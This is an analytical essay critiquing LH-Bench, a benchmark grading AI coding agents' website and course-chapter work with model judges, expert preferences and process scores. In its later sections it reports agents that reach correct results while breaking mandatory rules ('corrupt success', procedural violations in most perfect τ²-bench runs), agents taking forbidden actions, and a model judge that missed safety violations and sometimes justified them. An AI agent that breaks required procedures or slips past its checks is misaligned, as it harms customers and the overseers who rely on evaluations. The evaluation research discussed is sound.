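Some independent evidence favours the experts. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an earlier benchmark, ResearchRubrics, found that concrete examples improved grading and that having a language model expand the criteria made it worse. But when *Agreement Without Alignment* clarified the wording of existing rubrics, model judges agreed more with one another and no more with people. Three judges who all misread a criterion in the same way would have a high kappa. LH-Bench's kappa of 0.60 is therefore evidence that its scores are repeatable,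 but little evidence that they are right.

The judges agreed more on build verification than on any other criterion, and they scored Gemini CLI highest on it and Codex lowest. But the expert who compared the finished sites preferred Codex's to Gemini CLI's by a wide margin. Three agents are too few to show that the criterion is misleading, but its high kappa doesn't mean it predicts which site is better.

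### The same ranking from different verdicts

LH-Bench also compares its model judges with a human expert. On single design runs, kappa between the expert and the models was 0.08 for the product score and 0.06 for the process score. If two verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.08 means 54% agreement, compared with 50% by chance.

Chandwani and Gupta nevertheless argue that the scores are valid, because Gemini CLI ranks below the other two agents on the product score, on the process score and in the expert's judgment. Judges can rank agents in the same order even if they agree on individual tasks no more often than chance predicts. Suppose two judges compare agents A and B on 100 tasks, and each prefers A on 70 of them, so both rank A first. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on about 58 tasks, which is the number expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.

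The shared ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because with three agents, two random rankings would put the same one last a third of the time. The product scores don't clearly separate Gemini CLI from the other two either. Codex is closer to Gemini CLI (0.21 points) than to Claude Code (0.25), and all three margins of error overlap. Only the process score and the expert clearly set Gemini CLI apart.

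Results for the course chapters are similar. Here, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model judge, and human experts compared the agents' work on the same chapters. Each figure is the share of comparisons an agent won, with ties counted as half:

| Agent | Human experts | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81.5% | 69.0% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 34.2% | 47.8% |

The experts and the model agreed on the best agent, but they reached the same result in only 52.0% of individual comparisons (kappa 0.082). The model also rated Gemini CLI much more favourably than the experts did. Chandwani and Gupta suggest that the model gave more weight to polish and the experts more to accurate content and good teaching. Alternatively, the judge may have favoured its own model's work, since both it and Gemini CLI ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The design tasks show no obvious sign of this, because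 Gemini gave all three agents generous process scores.

Chandwani and Gupta partly blame the low kappa on ties. When the model scored each criterion on a three-point scale, it produced ties in 74 of the 275 comparisons, while people called only 36 ties. A five-point scale cut the model's ties to 38, but kappa rose only from 0.073 to 0.082, so the mismatch in ties can't have been the main cause.

They also credit the five-point scale with more precise scores, because the margins of error shrank by 26% to 38%. Part of that drop comes from how they convert the scores. They divide a score of 1 to 5 by 5, so the lowest possible result is 0.2 instead of 0. This makes the scale a fifth shorter and would shrink the margins by 20% even if the judge were no more precise. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports better results from a coarser scale. Its model judges matched people about 20 points more closely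 when the only options were "met" and "not met" than when partial credit was also allowed, though two options are easier to match than three.

Model judges can do much better than 0.08. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses expert rubrics for professional questions, two of the three judges reached a kappa of about 0.60 with experts, close to the experts' agreement with each other (0.589). But those judges and experts only had to decide whether a response met a given criterion. In LH-Bench, a weighted score is checked against a person's preference between whole sites. A model may apply the rubric correctly and still disagree with the expert because the rubric leaves out something the expert cares about or gives it the wrong weight.

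The product judge may also lack information. *PerceptUI* (2026) found that judges who saw only screenshots agreed poorly with people about AI-generated websites, and suggests that some preferences depend on how a site works in use. LH-Bench's expert had links to the working sites as well as pictures.

Shi and colleagues show one way to find the cause. Two people scored each piece of an agent's work on 11 criteria, and a third settled the final scores. The researchers then compared a model judge's scores with those on each criterion and rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds. The revised judge agreed with the human reference on whether the work was usable at all 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for people. This is raw agreement on an easy distinction, so kappa would be lower, but the method would at least show LH-Bench's developers which criteria the models misjudge.

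For now, LH-Bench's scores are better suited to comparing agents over many tasks than to judging a particular site. One use its developers have in mind is giving agents feedback on long tasks as they learn. This is a problem because training rewards individual runs, where the scores have almost no relation to the expert's preferences.

### One expert's votes

The expert's preferences aren't a firm standard either, because a single person cast all 135 votes on the design tasks. Chandwani and Gupta checked for some kinds of bias and found that the expert chose the site labelled A 52% of the time, so position had little effect. Only 4.2% of the preferences were circular, as when someone prefers one site to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The expert was therefore consistent, but another expert could be just as consistent and prefer different sites.

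Trained designers often disagree. In *DesignPref* (2025), pairs of designers chose the same interface 62.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.248. They agreed most on forms (72%) and only slightly more than half the time on login screens. LH-Bench's expert could check each site against the original design, which should make the choice less personal. Even so, no model could be expected to predict one designer's choices very closely, so 0.08 is a less poor result when compared with 0.25 than with perfect agreement, which would be 1.

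Codex won 56.8% of its comparisons, Claude Code 55.1% and Gemini CLI 31.1%. Codex and Claude Code are effectively tied. Gemini CLI's deficit is barely statistically significant against each of them (*p* = 0.036 and 0.047), and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three pairs of agents. Several votes also concern the same task, so the 135 votes provide less information than 135 unrelated votes would.

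The expert rated only the winning sites, so the pass rates of 57.9% for Codex, 54.5% for Claude Code and 52.4% for Gemini CLI don't measure how often each agent produces a usable site. The rates are close even though Gemini CLI lost most often. Chandwani and Gupta call 16% of the tasks easy for all agents, but without ratings for the losing sites, they can't know whether those sites were any good. Their label for the hardest 13% is safer, since if the better of two sites fails, the other probably would too.

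The paper's totals don't quite match, either. It reports 135 votes, but its results table adds up to 136 wins, and the pass rates cover 149 winning sites. The differences are too small to change the ranking, but they make the analysis harder to check.

### When the route should count

Anthropic's guide advises engineers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody expected. The same objection applies to LH-Bench's process score. An agent that writes its components first and then moves all the colours into a token file can't score a 4, even if it ends up with the same code as an agent that started with the token file. On build verification, an agent that previews a flawless site and finds nothing to fix seems unable to score above 3, while one that makes a mistake and repairs it can score higher.

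The test of the workflow guide has the same circularity, because the guide describes the steps that earn points. Process scores would probably rise somewhat with the guide even if the sites were no better. Chandwani and Gupta ran agents with and without the guide on three tasks, which gave seven pairs of runs. The average process score was 0.33 points higher with the guide, with a gain of 0.87 for Codex and 0.05 for Gemini CLI. Chandwani and Gupta acknowledge that seven pairs are too few for firm conclusions.

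Two other results from this test don't depend on the rubric. Claude Code's average cost per run fell from $6.45 to $3.75 with the guide, and the paper says only two of the seven runs without the guide produced a site that could be published, compared with nearly all runs with it. In the paper's main experiment, however, agents with the guide published their sites in only 78 of 96 runs (81%), and Codex did so in only 21 of 34. The agents without the guide had just a one-line description of the task, so a slightly longer description might have had much of the same effect.

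The case for grading the process is much stronger when the steps matter in themselves. In one of *CXBench*'s banking tasks, the agent has to give the customer certain disclosures before it files a dispute over a transaction, and a bank can't excuse a missing disclosure just because the form was correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it *corrupt success* when an agent reaches the right result by breaking a mandatory rule.

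Some broken rules are less serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). One common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the model did in 128 of 140 runs. The rules forbid this, but it often makes no difference to the result, so counting it the same as a missing confirmation exaggerates the problem.

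*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits its strictest process checks to clearly prohibited actions. Of its 300 tasks, 86 have forbidden actions, 125 in all. An agent that takes one scores 0 for the task, regardless of the quality of its work. Otherwise, the agent can complete the task in any way. A script searches the records for these actions because a model judge proved unreliable. The judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations (44%) even though it had the full conversation and the grader's source code, and sometimes its output justified the agent's behavior.

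LH-Bench could also use a script to check some of its criteria, if they are as easy to observe as Chandwani and Gupta say. For example, the order in which an agent created two files is recorded, so three models don't need to judge it. That would leave the models to score criteria that need judgment, such as whether the components are well designed, where their scores currently agree least.

Where no rule is at stake, process scores are most useful for explaining why a run went well or badly. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared process scores with task success in 13,641 runs and found a correlation of 0.466, so each provides a good deal of information that the other doesn't. In one run, the agent got a perfect task score but only 0.38 for process, because it spent eight steps on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer. A developer would want to know about those searches, but it would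 be odd to call the run a failure when the user got the right answer. LH-Bench sensibly reports process and product separately, so readers who care only about the finished site can ignore the process score.

### How new the approach is

Chandwani and Gupta present LH-Bench as a move away from binary grading. Their comparison table lists seven other benchmarks, including WebArena, SWE-bench, OSWorld and τ-bench. They label the grading of five as "binary" and list one as graded by unit tests and one by a vision model. LH-Bench is the only entry with expert rubrics, and they call its grading "multi-tier".

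The contrast depends on which benchmarks Chandwani and Gupta chose for their table. They left out PaperBench, which had used experts' weighted rubrics and partial credit since April 2025, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which had people compare agents' work with professionals' later that year. They also left out TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks that, as Ye and colleagues note, has checkpoints within each task. They discuss ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II, which both use expert rubrics, in the text but not in the table. The "binary" label for OSWorld is also slightly wrong, because some of its scripts can give partial credit.

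*Figma2Code* also uses real design files. It has 213 cases from the Figma community, more than six times as many as LH-Bench, and it isn't in the table either.

Papers that introduce a benchmark often include a table like this, and it tends to favour the new benchmark. In Ye and colleagues' version, Claw-Eval gets full marks in all six columns, no other benchmark gets them in more than three, and TheAgentCompany is again missing. LH-Bench does add a set of runs with a process score, a product score and a human preference for the same work. These data allowed Chandwani and Gupta to discover and report that their judges' verdicts on single runs barely matched the expert's.
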